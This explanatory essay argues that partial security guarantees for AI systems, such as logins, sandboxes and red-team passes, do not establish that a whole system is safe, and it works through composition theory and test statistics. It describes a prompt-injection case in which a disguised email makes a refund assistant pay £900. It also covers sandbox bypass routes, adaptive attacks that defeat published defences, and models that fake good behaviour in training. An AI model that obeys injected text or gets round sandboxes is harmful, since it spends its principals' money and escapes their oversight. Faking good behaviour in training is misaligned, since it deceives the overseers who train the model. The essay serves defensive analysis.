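# How partial security guarantees get misread as claims that a whole AI system is safe

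## What a security guarantee says and what a safety claim adds

A security guarantee is a statement that part of a system has a certain property under specified threats and conditions. A bank may guarantee that nobody can open an account page without a password and a one-time code. A software firm may guarantee that a program cannot write files outside one folder. Companies that sell AI systems now issue similar guarantees about login checks, isolation and tests, and many of these guarantees are true and useful.

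A whole-system safety claim is the much broader claim that a system, as deployed with its users, tools and surroundings, will not cause unacceptable harm. Customers, managers and regulators mostly want to know about the whole system, but most of the evidence they receive is about parts. People, sometimes including the engineers who built the part, then treat evidence about a part as if it settled whether the whole system is safe.

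### Safety and security

Security is protection against attackers, meaning anyone who tries to steal from a system, alter it, misuse it or stop it working. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from any cause, including an attack, a bug, a bad design or a tired operator's mistake.

The word "unacceptable" matters in that definition because nobody can promise zero accidents. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international reference for safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"). *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that very occasionally hits someone. The robot may still count as safe enough if its makers can show that it hits people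 far less often than human operators do. The chapter counts stress, financial loss and pollution as harms, as well as injury, and treats safety as a property of whole systems only. A model can cause harm only through software that moves something in the world or a person who acts on the output.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety more narrowly, restricting it to unintended harm and putting deliberate attacks under AI security. On these definitions, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can protect its data from theft but be unsafe because of its biases. The distinction helps in choosing tools. For example, a checksum catches random noise on a line but is useless against an adversary who alters the message and recomputes the checksum. The distinction helps less when a customer asks whether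 a system could lose their money, because the loss is the same whether a trick or a bug causes it. The wider sense of safety fits that question better, and it makes security one of several contributors to safety.

In Chinese a single word, anquan, covers both safety and security. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants engineers to keep anquan for safety and use anbao for security. Suppose, for example, that the developers of a self-driving car argue that they have a mitigation for every hazard they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install a version that changes a threshold in the car's perception software, and this security attack would defeat the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review papers call both kinds of problem anquan, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask who might attack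 the update channel.

English speakers often blur "safety" and "security", even though they have a word for each. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials, and put more emphasis on national security and criminal misuse.

### The four parts of scope

Four things define the scope of any security guarantee: the property it promises, the boundary of the part it covers, the threats it takes into account, and the conditions and date on which it holds. Engineers call the list of attackers, their abilities and their routes of attack a threat model. For reviews of AI systems, Zhao similarly lists the claim, the system boundary within which it applies, the class of risk it addresses, and the evidence for it.

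Authentication means checking who or what is making a request. The American standards agency NIST sets rules for it in government systems, and *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) states their scope carefully. The property is that the person logging in controls the secrets that belong to the account and, on a return visit, is with reasonable assurance the same person as last time. The boundary is login over a network, not entry to a building. The threats include theft of a password or key, but the rules explicitly exclude users who hand one over willingly, since few technical controls can catch that. The conditions come in three levels. The lowest requires only one factor, such as a password. The highest requires the user to prove control of two factors and the login to rest on a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device.

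None of this concerns what the person does next. NIST's *Glossary* has a separate entry for "authorize", the decision to grant access, and even a rightly authorized request can do harm.

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to stop the program inside it from affecting anything outside. Anthropic supplies one with Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, and documents its limits at length. In this sandbox, the operating system controls which files and internet domains can be reached by shell commands, the typed instructions that start other programs. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages work outside the sandbox. Hostile code might also get around the network filter. By default, the filter relies on the site name a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so the code could reach a forbidden site by giving the name of a permitted one. gVisor's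 *Security Model*, which documents another sandbox, mentions hardware side channels, a threat that applies to any program on a machine, sandboxed or not. These channels leak information through the physical behaviour of the processor.

A hurried reader would miss the conditions on Anthropic's sandbox. It is off by default and does not run on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has changed a setting to prevent this.

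In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, as an attacker would. A pass has the same four limits, though test reports often leave some of them out. The property is that these testers, in these attempts, did not obtain the behaviour they sought. The boundary is the version they tested, with whatever tools it had. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats the outcome of red teaming as an estimate relative to a threat model, so a success rate can't be interpreted without one. The number of attempts is a condition too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should move anyone's belief. A clean result on a modest benchmark is strong evidence against a harm that would be fairly common. If the harm would occur below a certain rate, which depends on the number of trials, no fixed set of test questions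 of practical size can supply the required evidence.

### An assistant that reads email and pays refunds

Imagine a retailer whose AI assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The retailer has three guarantees for it, all of them honest.

| Part of scope | Login checks | Sandbox | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Only holders of valid credentials can use the refund service | The assistant cannot reach other files or other servers | No tester obtained private data or an undeserved refund |
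| Boundary | The entrance to the refund service | The process in which the assistant runs | The assistant's chat window |
| Threats | Stolen or guessed credentials | Code that tries to break out | 400 hostile chat messages |
| Conditions and date | Credentials stay secret | Mail server and refund service on the permitted list | The March version, with test accounts |

A stranger emails to complain about a late parcel. Under the complaint, the stranger has written, in the style of an internal note, that a supervisor has approved a £900 refund to the card below. The assistant treats this as an instruction and pays the refund.

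The retailer has lost £900, but all three guarantees remain true. The refund service checked the caller's credentials, which were valid because they were the assistant's own. The assistant stayed in its sandbox and connected to the mail server and the refund service, both on the permitted list. The testers' report is still accurate because nobody sent the assistant a hostile email in March.

Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to the way language models work. A model receives its developer's instructions and the outside text as one stream and predicts what comes next. It has no internal separation between text to obey and text only to read. Older software had a similar fault, which let attackers insert commands into database queries, and engineers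 fixed it by separating commands from data. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models and describes them as "inherently confusable" deputies. A deputy is a component with privileges that it can use on other people's behalf, and an outsider without those privileges tricks it into using them.

David C's advice is therefore to limit what the model can do. The post passes on a rule of thumb, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. A stranger cannot issue refunds, so an assistant processing a stranger's email should not be able to either. The rule restricts the connection between the mailbox and the refund service, which none of the retailer's three guarantees covers. Guarantees about the parts do not add up to a safe whole, partly because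 harm can arise in the connections between them.

The pattern is older than AI. NIST's glossary describes an attack called cross-site request forgery. A customer with a bank's website open in one window clicks a malicious link in an email, and the browser sends the bank an order to transfer money. The bank has authenticated the right customer, but the customer never wanted the transfer.

The retailer's other protections were still worth the money. The login checks kept the stranger from calling the refund service directly, and without the sandbox the same email might have led the assistant to copy payroll files. Anthropic describes sandboxing as reducing the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk, and adds that an agent with any route to the internet can still leak data it can read.

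### Four ways to misread a guarantee

A scope error is reading a guarantee as covering more than it states. It can happen in any of the four parts of scope.

A team that lets an AI agent write code inside a sandbox might skip its usual review because the agent was sandboxed. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional University of Cambridge guide for its own engineers, warns against this because isolation protects the machine the agent runs on but is no evidence that the agent's code is correct or safe to release.

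It is easy to mistake what Claude Code's sandbox covers. The sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's built-in reading tool runs outside it and follows different rules. A programmer who uses the sandbox settings to block reading a folder of passwords may wrongly assume that the agent can no longer see the folder, even though the setting does not stop the built-in tool.

A security guarantee may cover only some threats. Suppose a firm adopts strong authentication and concludes that the name in its records is always the person who did the work. That conclusion is wrong if an employee lends a login to a colleague, because the protections in NIST's guidelines are against theft and don't cover willing sharing.

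Errors about conditions and date can arise as time passes, even if everyone understood the guarantee at first. In June, the retailer replaces the model behind its assistant and gives the assistant access to discount codes, but its website still shows the March test result, which predates both changes.

These errors also combine. Suppose a manager reasons that the assistant is safe to leave alone with the refund budget because it has strong logins, a sandbox and a passed red-team test. This reasoning extends the property guaranteed by the login checks from "the caller is genuine" to "the request is harmless". It also extends the threats covered by the red-team test from chat messages to everything a stranger might send.

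### Where the error comes from

Sometimes the issuer overclaims. An earlier version of Anthropic's sandbox documentation told users that even if an attacker manipulated the agent through prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". It then listed specific protections, including that the agent could not send data to an attacker's servers. Further down the same page, Anthropic warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com might let data out, and that the network filter could in some cases be bypassed. Anthropic knew the limits and published them, but a reader who stopped at the list came away with a false belief. Anthropic has since removed the quoted sentence and now calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". David C warns buyers about the same kind of overclaim, advising them to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection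 and to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces it.

In other cases the issuer states the limits carefully, but people leave them out when they pass the result on. The retailer's testers write a thirty-page report, listing every type of attack they tried in an appendix. The security team sends the board a one-paragraph summary. A salesperson puts "independently red-teamed" on a slide, and a client's purchasing officer ticks a box marked "security testing: yes". Nobody has lied, but the client's record leaves out the property, the boundary, the threats and the date, and shows only that the system was tested.

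Readers can also infer too much from a statement that is complete and clearly visible. Docker, whose sandboxes run AI agents inside small virtual machines, states that an agent can reach nothing on the user's computer except what the user explicitly shares. It then explains that one common way of starting a sandbox shares the current folder, and that with a direct connection the agent edits the files there in place. Someone who notices only that the agent "can reach nothing on the user's computer" may believe their project is out of its reach, even though the agent can change the project's files directly in this setup.

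Who can correct the error depends on where it arose. An issuer that overclaimed can rewrite the page. If the guarantee's limits were lost when others repeated it, those limits need wording short enough to fit on a slide. A reader's mistaken inference is the hardest of the three to correct, because the reader made it even though the wording was accurate.

### Assurance cases and system cards

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and, since about 2024, AI developers have also taken it up. The definition the paper quotes requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating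 environment", so an argument that leaves out the setting is not a safety case. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones and tie evidence to each, so they have to write down how a guarantee about a part is supposed to support a conclusion about the whole.

A system card is the report an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It may contain dozens of partial results, each with its own scope. If the developer doesn't also explain the argument that connects these results, readers have to construct it themselves.

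## Why guarantees about parts do not add up to a safe whole

The retailer's manager concluded that the assistant was safe because its login checks, its sandbox and its test result were all sound. This is the fallacy of composition, the mistake of concluding that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. For example, one spectator at a football match can get a better view by standing up, but hardly anyone gets a better view when the whole crowd stands.

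A property shared by every part sometimes belongs to the whole. A table made entirely of wooden parts is wooden, but a table made entirely of light parts may still be heavy. Arguing from the parts to the whole therefore needs an extra premise, that the property in question survives when the parts are combined. Many safety engineers hold that this premise is false for safety. For several kinds of security, computer scientists have proved whether it holds, and the answer depends on the exact property and on how the parts connect.

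### Accidents in which no part fails

In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the best-known case that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact with one another and with their surroundings. She separates safety from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can measure the reliability of a valve on its own, but they cannot determine its safety that way, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another.

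The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though its landing legs and software both met their requirements. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, which was normal for those legs. The software's specification treated such a signal as touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Making the software more reliable would not have helped, because shutting down the engines was what its specification required.

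Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Another happened at a British chemical plant, where a computer controlled a catalyst valve and a water valve. Every component worked as specified, but together they put the reactor into a dangerous state. A mechanical interlock could have kept the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve was closed. Nobody could discover the need for that interlock by inspecting either valve alone, because it depends on how the two valves work together.

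Safe systems can contain unreliable parts. Old railway signals had a weight that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke, so a common failure left the trains safe.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify the constraints that the system must never violate, then make sure something enforces each of them. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of the current state. The model in the lander's software was wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* also had a wrong model, because he left port believing that the doors to the car deck were shut. The retailer's assistant treated a stranger's note as a supervisor's approval. That system lacked the constraint that nobody gets a refund without approval from someone entitled to give it.

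Extra protection can even introduce a new way to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

These cases prove that reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe, but Leveson chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen without a failed part. Many accidents still begin with something breaking, as she accepts in her book, and a guarantee that prevents the breakage prevents those accidents.

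### Two secure machines that leak when joined

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion from work on military computers that held both secret and unclassified information. One definition of security for these computers, deducibility security, requires that an uncleared user can never use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

Daryl McCullough studied whether such properties still hold when machines are connected, in papers that include *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a later report by Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, gives a worked counterexample.

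Machine A receives secret messages and also sends its own at unpredictable moments. At some point it issues a public "stop" signal, then prints "odd" or "even" to match the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far. An outsider who reads "odd" learns nothing about the incoming messages, because the machine may have sent one of its own and changed the count. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of issuing it. Each machine is secure by the definition.

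When the two machines are connected, each machine's secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside the pair, the counts match and both machines print the same word. So if one prints "odd" and the other "even", the outsider can deduce that at least one secret message did arrive from outside the pair. Neither machine alone reveals this. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that designers can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

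The problem occurs when "stop" arrives immediately after a secret message, before machine B can send one of its own to restore the count. McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Two internal states of a machine are equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and two sequences of messages are equivalent if their public parts match. In a restrictive machine, equivalent inputs to equivalent states lead to equivalent states, and equivalent states can produce equivalent outputs. So a secret message alone must leave the public part of the state unchanged. Machine B breaks this rule because every secret message flips its count between odd and even.

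*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness as composable, meaning that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. An untrusted program, even a malicious one, is harmless in such a system if it can receive information only from its own security level or below and send only to its own level or above. This guarantee depends on limiting the program's connections, so nobody has to inspect what the program does.

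Whether a security property of the parts holds for the whole system depends on how the parts connect as well as on the property. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares systems that run side by side, systems in which one feeds the other, and systems in which each feeds the other. Security properties generally survive when systems run side by side, and many survive when information flows one way. Only a few of the properties McLean examines are certain to survive feedback, and for the rest the result depends on the particular systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, under which secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, survives composition without feedback. They also gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. An AI agent that sends a command, reads the result and chooses its next command is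 in a feedback loop with its tools, so theorems that assume no feedback do not cover it.

McLean also explains how a faithful implementation of a secure design can be insecure. If a design permits every possible behaviour, an outsider learns nothing from its public outputs, because any of them could accompany any secret input. A programmer could implement that design with a program that does only some of what is permitted, repeating each secret input as a public output a moment later. The design permits every run of this program, but the program publishes secrets. Security here is a property of the whole set of possible runs, so checking runs one at a time cannot establish it.

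Current tools such as JSFlow, Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce a security condition, but two programs that each satisfy it can become insecure when they run in parallel. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld examine this condition in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*.

### When composition works

One way to combine guarantees is to write down what each depends on. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer specifies the assumptions a part relies on about its surroundings and what the part guarantees if they hold. To join two parts, the engineer checks that each part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumptions.

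Suppose the retailer's refund service guarantees that it pays only approved refunds, assuming that every caller has confirmed the approval. The assistant guarantees that it confirms approvals, assuming that notes that appear to come from supervisors really do. But the mailbox doesn't guarantee who wrote a note, so the assistant's assumption is unsupported, and the two guarantees don't show that the whole system pays only approved refunds. An engineer can find this gap on paper before anyone loses money.

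McLean describes a formal version by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Their specification of a part includes the runs in which the part behaves as intended and the runs in which its surroundings violate its input restrictions. An engineer can then use a composition principle to work out from the parts' specifications whether the whole system meets its own specification. The principle applies to properties that each run either has or lacks, such as "the doors never open between stations". McLean shows that it does not apply directly to the secrecy properties above, because those are properties of sets of runs.

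Cryptography has a stronger result. In 2001 Ran Canetti introduced universal composability, a security standard that compares a real protocol with an ideal version in which a perfectly trustworthy party does the job, such as delivering a message unaltered. A protocol meets this standard if, for every attack on it, there is a corresponding attack on the ideal version such that no outside observer can tell the two situations apart, even one who supplies the inputs, reads the outputs and interacts with the attacker throughout. Canetti proved that a protocol that meets the standard can replace the ideal version inside any larger protocol, even with many other protocols running at once.

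This definition is so strict that some basic tasks are impossible unless the parties share some trusted setup, such as a random string that nobody has rigged. The theorem also preserves only what the designers specified. A perfectly secure messaging protocol proves that an order came from the assistant's account, but it will deliver the order even if it is foolish.

### Three layers and a shared cause

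Developers often respond to imperfect protections by using several layers, in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which fails in one attack out of 100, and an attack succeeds only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a successful attack is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three together. It might be a phrasing that none of the layers recognises, or an outage that switches them all off. The shared cause occurs in one attack out of 1,000. The other failures remain independent, at nine in 1,000 for each layer, so the total is about

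0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001.

The system now fails about once in 1,000 attacks, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested, even though each layer's test result is the same. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change that rate. Even if only a hundredth of each layer's failures shared a cause, the system would fail about once in 10,000 attacks. Beyond a certain point, removing the shared cause prevents far more failures than improving any single layer.

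A single cause can disable several protections at once, and such causes are easy to overlook. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives the example of a company that copies its data to two data centres but puts both in Miami, where one hurricane can destroy them. Poor upkeep can be another such cause. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) recounts that the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery involved inoperative alarms and level sensors and a blowout drum that was too small.

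*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of shared causes of failure in AI safety. It compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques suit the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share almost all their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a model learned to fake good behaviour during training, or if checking an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it.

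More promisingly, they find that two other techniques have largely different weaknesses. One has AI systems debate each other before a human judge. The other finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven techniques avoids the risk that a model generalises badly from its training to new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. A shared weakness in their table means only that two techniques could fail under the same condition, so the calculation above can't use their results directly. Still, a developer who multiplies failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, and Dung and Mai give good reasons to doubt that assumption for the most widely used techniques.

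### How far a pass should move belief

A buyer can learn little about whether a whole system is safe from accurate evidence about one part. Suppose a buyer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe system would pass a test 95% of the time. An unsafe one would still pass 60% of the time, because the test covers the chat window and many of the dangers lie elsewhere.

Imagine 200 such systems, half of them safe. About 95 of the safe ones pass, and so do 60 of the unsafe ones. Of the 155 that pass, 95 are safe, so the buyer's confidence should rise from 50% to

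95 / 155 ≈ 61%.

The pass gives the buyer some evidence that the system is safe, but it is far from conclusive. A failure would be more informative. Only five safe systems fail, compared with 40 unsafe ones, so a failure should lower the buyer's confidence that the system is safe to about 11%.

A pass is weak evidence mainly because unsafe systems also pass 60% of the time. Even if safe systems always passed, a pass would raise confidence that a system is safe only to 62.5%. If unsafe systems instead passed 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%. A certificate that reports only "passed" leaves out how often unsafe systems pass, which is the number the buyer most needs.

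More tests help if they miss different unsafe systems. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise the buyer's confidence to about 71%. If the second test let through exactly the same unsafe systems as the first, confidence would stay at 61%, for the same reason that a layer with a shared weakness adds little.

### The dispute over whether models can be safe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the argument about parts and wholes to AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use the model.

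Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click a link. Its text is unremarkable, and the danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary office email. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

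The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. It also allows exceptions. For example, training a model to refuse to produce sexual imagery of children makes sense because such imagery is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

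The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking where anyone can judge safety, while O'Keefe is asking where to put safeguards. A trained refusal can be an excellent safeguard without being evidence that every product built on the model is safe. They still disagree about how often the model has enough context to refuse the right things. In the phishing example, the attacker gives the model a small writing task and withholds the rest. An AI agent that builds the fake page, writes the email and sends it has much more context, which favours O'Keefe. But an attacker can split the work among several sessions or models, and then Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies again.

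*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Upstream work examines questions that matter in many settings, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream work examines a system in its context of use, as when engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Upstream tests can reveal a danger before anyone chooses an application, but they cannot replace the downstream assessment.

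Snover goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that only systems can be safe or unsafe and that the words do not apply to components. In his example, a model can do little harm if the surrounding software permits only the answers "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", yet the same model could be dangerous advising an emergency room that has no doctor. His argument is persuasive for a model that restricted, but most products give a model far more freedom, and then its own tendencies matter a great deal. Snover's own method for building safe systems starts with understanding how the components fail, and tests of models can help with that.

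In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objects to the use of cybersecurity methods as evidence of safety. Schemes for scoring software vulnerabilities rank flaws that an attacker might exploit. A hiring program that unfairly rejects applicants may have no such flaw and may be working just as its designers intended.

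Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about red teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to learn whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers borrowed the term to describe probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would rather call boundary testing or stress testing. The name may suggest rigour that the work lacks and so give people false assurance.

Khlaaf still wants security analysis, but as one part of a wider safety assessment. The assessment should begin by describing the system's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. For an AI product, the description would cover the application, the users, the interfaces and the people it might affect. Khlaaf acknowledges that the assessment is seriously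 limited because nobody yet has a good general method for estimating how likely many AI failures are.

### When a partial guarantee supports a claim about the whole

Several recent proposals start from the whole system and work back to the parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's approach to AI and treats loss of control as a system operating outside its safety constraints. SEI (2026), a software institute at Carnegie Mellon, teaches the related hazard analysis method for systems that include AI. For the retailer, an analyst would start with the loss, money paid to strangers, and ask which commands could cause it and what might lead the assistant to issue them. The analyst would find the stranger's email early, because the analysis follows the path to the refund across every boundary between parts.

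In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose an architecture in which a supervisory model predicts the consequences of an agent's planned action. Software outside the agent controls its tools and permissions, and independent checks must come before any consequential action. They call the boundary of assurance "relative" because an assured system can become a component of a larger one, which then needs its own assurance. They report no tests of this design, so the paper does not settle whether these layers would fail independently.

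Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, offers a narrower and better supported guarantee. Each piece of text gets a trust label according to the channel it arrives on, such as the operator's instructions, a user's request or a web page. Ordinary code outside the model uses these labels to decide which operation to run and whether to permit an action. When several inputs are combined, the result gets the lowest of their labels, and nothing the model writes can trigger an action. There are few enough labels to check every case, so Shkolnikov can prove that untrusted text cannot authorise an action.

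The proof explicitly assumes that the operator, the labelling, the monitoring code and the component that carries out actions are all trustworthy, but it does not require the model to be. Shkolnikov distinguishes the proof from a separate defence, which is meant to stop hostile text from influencing the model's answers and is supported only by measurements. In one set of trials, that defence raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, and the share was 87% for attacks that adapted to it.

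Suppose the retailer adopts this design, labels all outside email as untrusted and requires a clerk's approval for refunds. It can then claim that nowhere in the whole system can a stranger's email trigger a refund without a clerk's approval. The guarantee supports this claim because it rules out that particular harm and because every route to the refund service passes through the monitoring code. If someone later adds a way to upload refunds from a spreadsheet, the guarantee will still be true of the monitoring code, but the claim about the whole system will need a new argument.

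The retailer also has to confirm that the guarantee's assumptions hold in its own system. If the mail server labels a stranger's message as the operator's, the proof no longer applies. Someone must be responsible for each assumption and recheck it after every change. If the claim relies on several layers, someone must also look for causes that could make them fail together, or else use the worse figure that would follow if such a cause existed.

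Designers can make all this easier by reducing the connections between parts, which leaves fewer ways for sound parts to combine badly. Dulac and colleagues explain that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors, limited how controllers hand over aircraft between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

The retailer would still need more evidence to support the broader claim that it will not lose money to fraudulent emails. The clerk may approve refunds after reading the assistant's summary of each complaint, and a stranger's text can sometimes influence that summary. The retailer would have to find out how often a misleading summary leads the clerk to approve a refund.

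## What a passed red-team test shows

In March, the retailer's testers sent its assistant 400 hostile chat messages and obtained neither an undeserved refund nor anyone's private data. This result puts a likely upper limit on how often the assistant fails on messages of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about how the assistant would handle an attacker who can keep trying and change the message after each refusal.

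### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the chance of the next. The chance that n trials are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

By the usual 95% standard, a clean test counts against any failure rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate the test leaves open, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

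n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day in similar ways, that rate means 3,000 failures a day.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. For the retailer's 400 messages, the limit is 0.75%, or about one message in 133.

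Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 might still comply with one such request in 174. A model that complies with one in 1,000 would pass the whole test 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a misleading pass below 5%, testers need about 300 trials for a failure that happens once in 100 attempts, 3,000 for one in 1,000 and 30,000 for one in 10,000.

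The trials in a real test are seldom independent. Test sets often contain many rewordings of the same few requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test with 1,000 prompts provides about as much information as one with 294 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

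### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate gives less protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%.

By the rule of three, a system that has passed 1,000 trials without a failure might still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a clean test can't rule out a successful attack by someone who tries as often as the testers did.

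How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A single fraudulent refund costs the retailer £900, and the retailer can limit its losses by blocking any sender after a few suspicious messages. But if one successful attack would expose the whole customer database, the retailer has to worry about the first one.

Real attempts aren't independent either. If the assistant always rejects a certain message, sending it 100 times achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

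Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial of the expert's method, not 100. A second trial would need another tester, or a fresh start with nothing carried over. If ten such trials all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard.

### Attackers do not choose at random

All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in later use, meaning the same mix in the same proportions. A pollster who interviews only city dwellers can't put a margin of error on the rural vote, however many people answer. Kaur points out that, for AI too, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs in use. The failures might all involve inputs that testers hardly tried but users send constantly.

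Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries, which is evidence that the tests don't represent ordinary use. The tests might resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for inputs that cause failures. If the retailer's assistant mishandled one possible message in a billion, ordinary customers and random tests would almost never send such a message. But an attacker who found one could send it every time.

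### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

In a static test, testers choose their attacks before they see the defence, whereas in an adaptive test they revise them in response to it. Several groups have measured how much difference this makes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defences that other researchers had published. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model do something it should refuse. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

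MetaSecAlign is a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in outside data. Fixed attacks against it had a reported success rate of 2%. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on a set of 80 tasks in which an AI agent handled messages, travel plans and office work. Against MELON, another defence, the success rate was 76% when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker knew everything about it.

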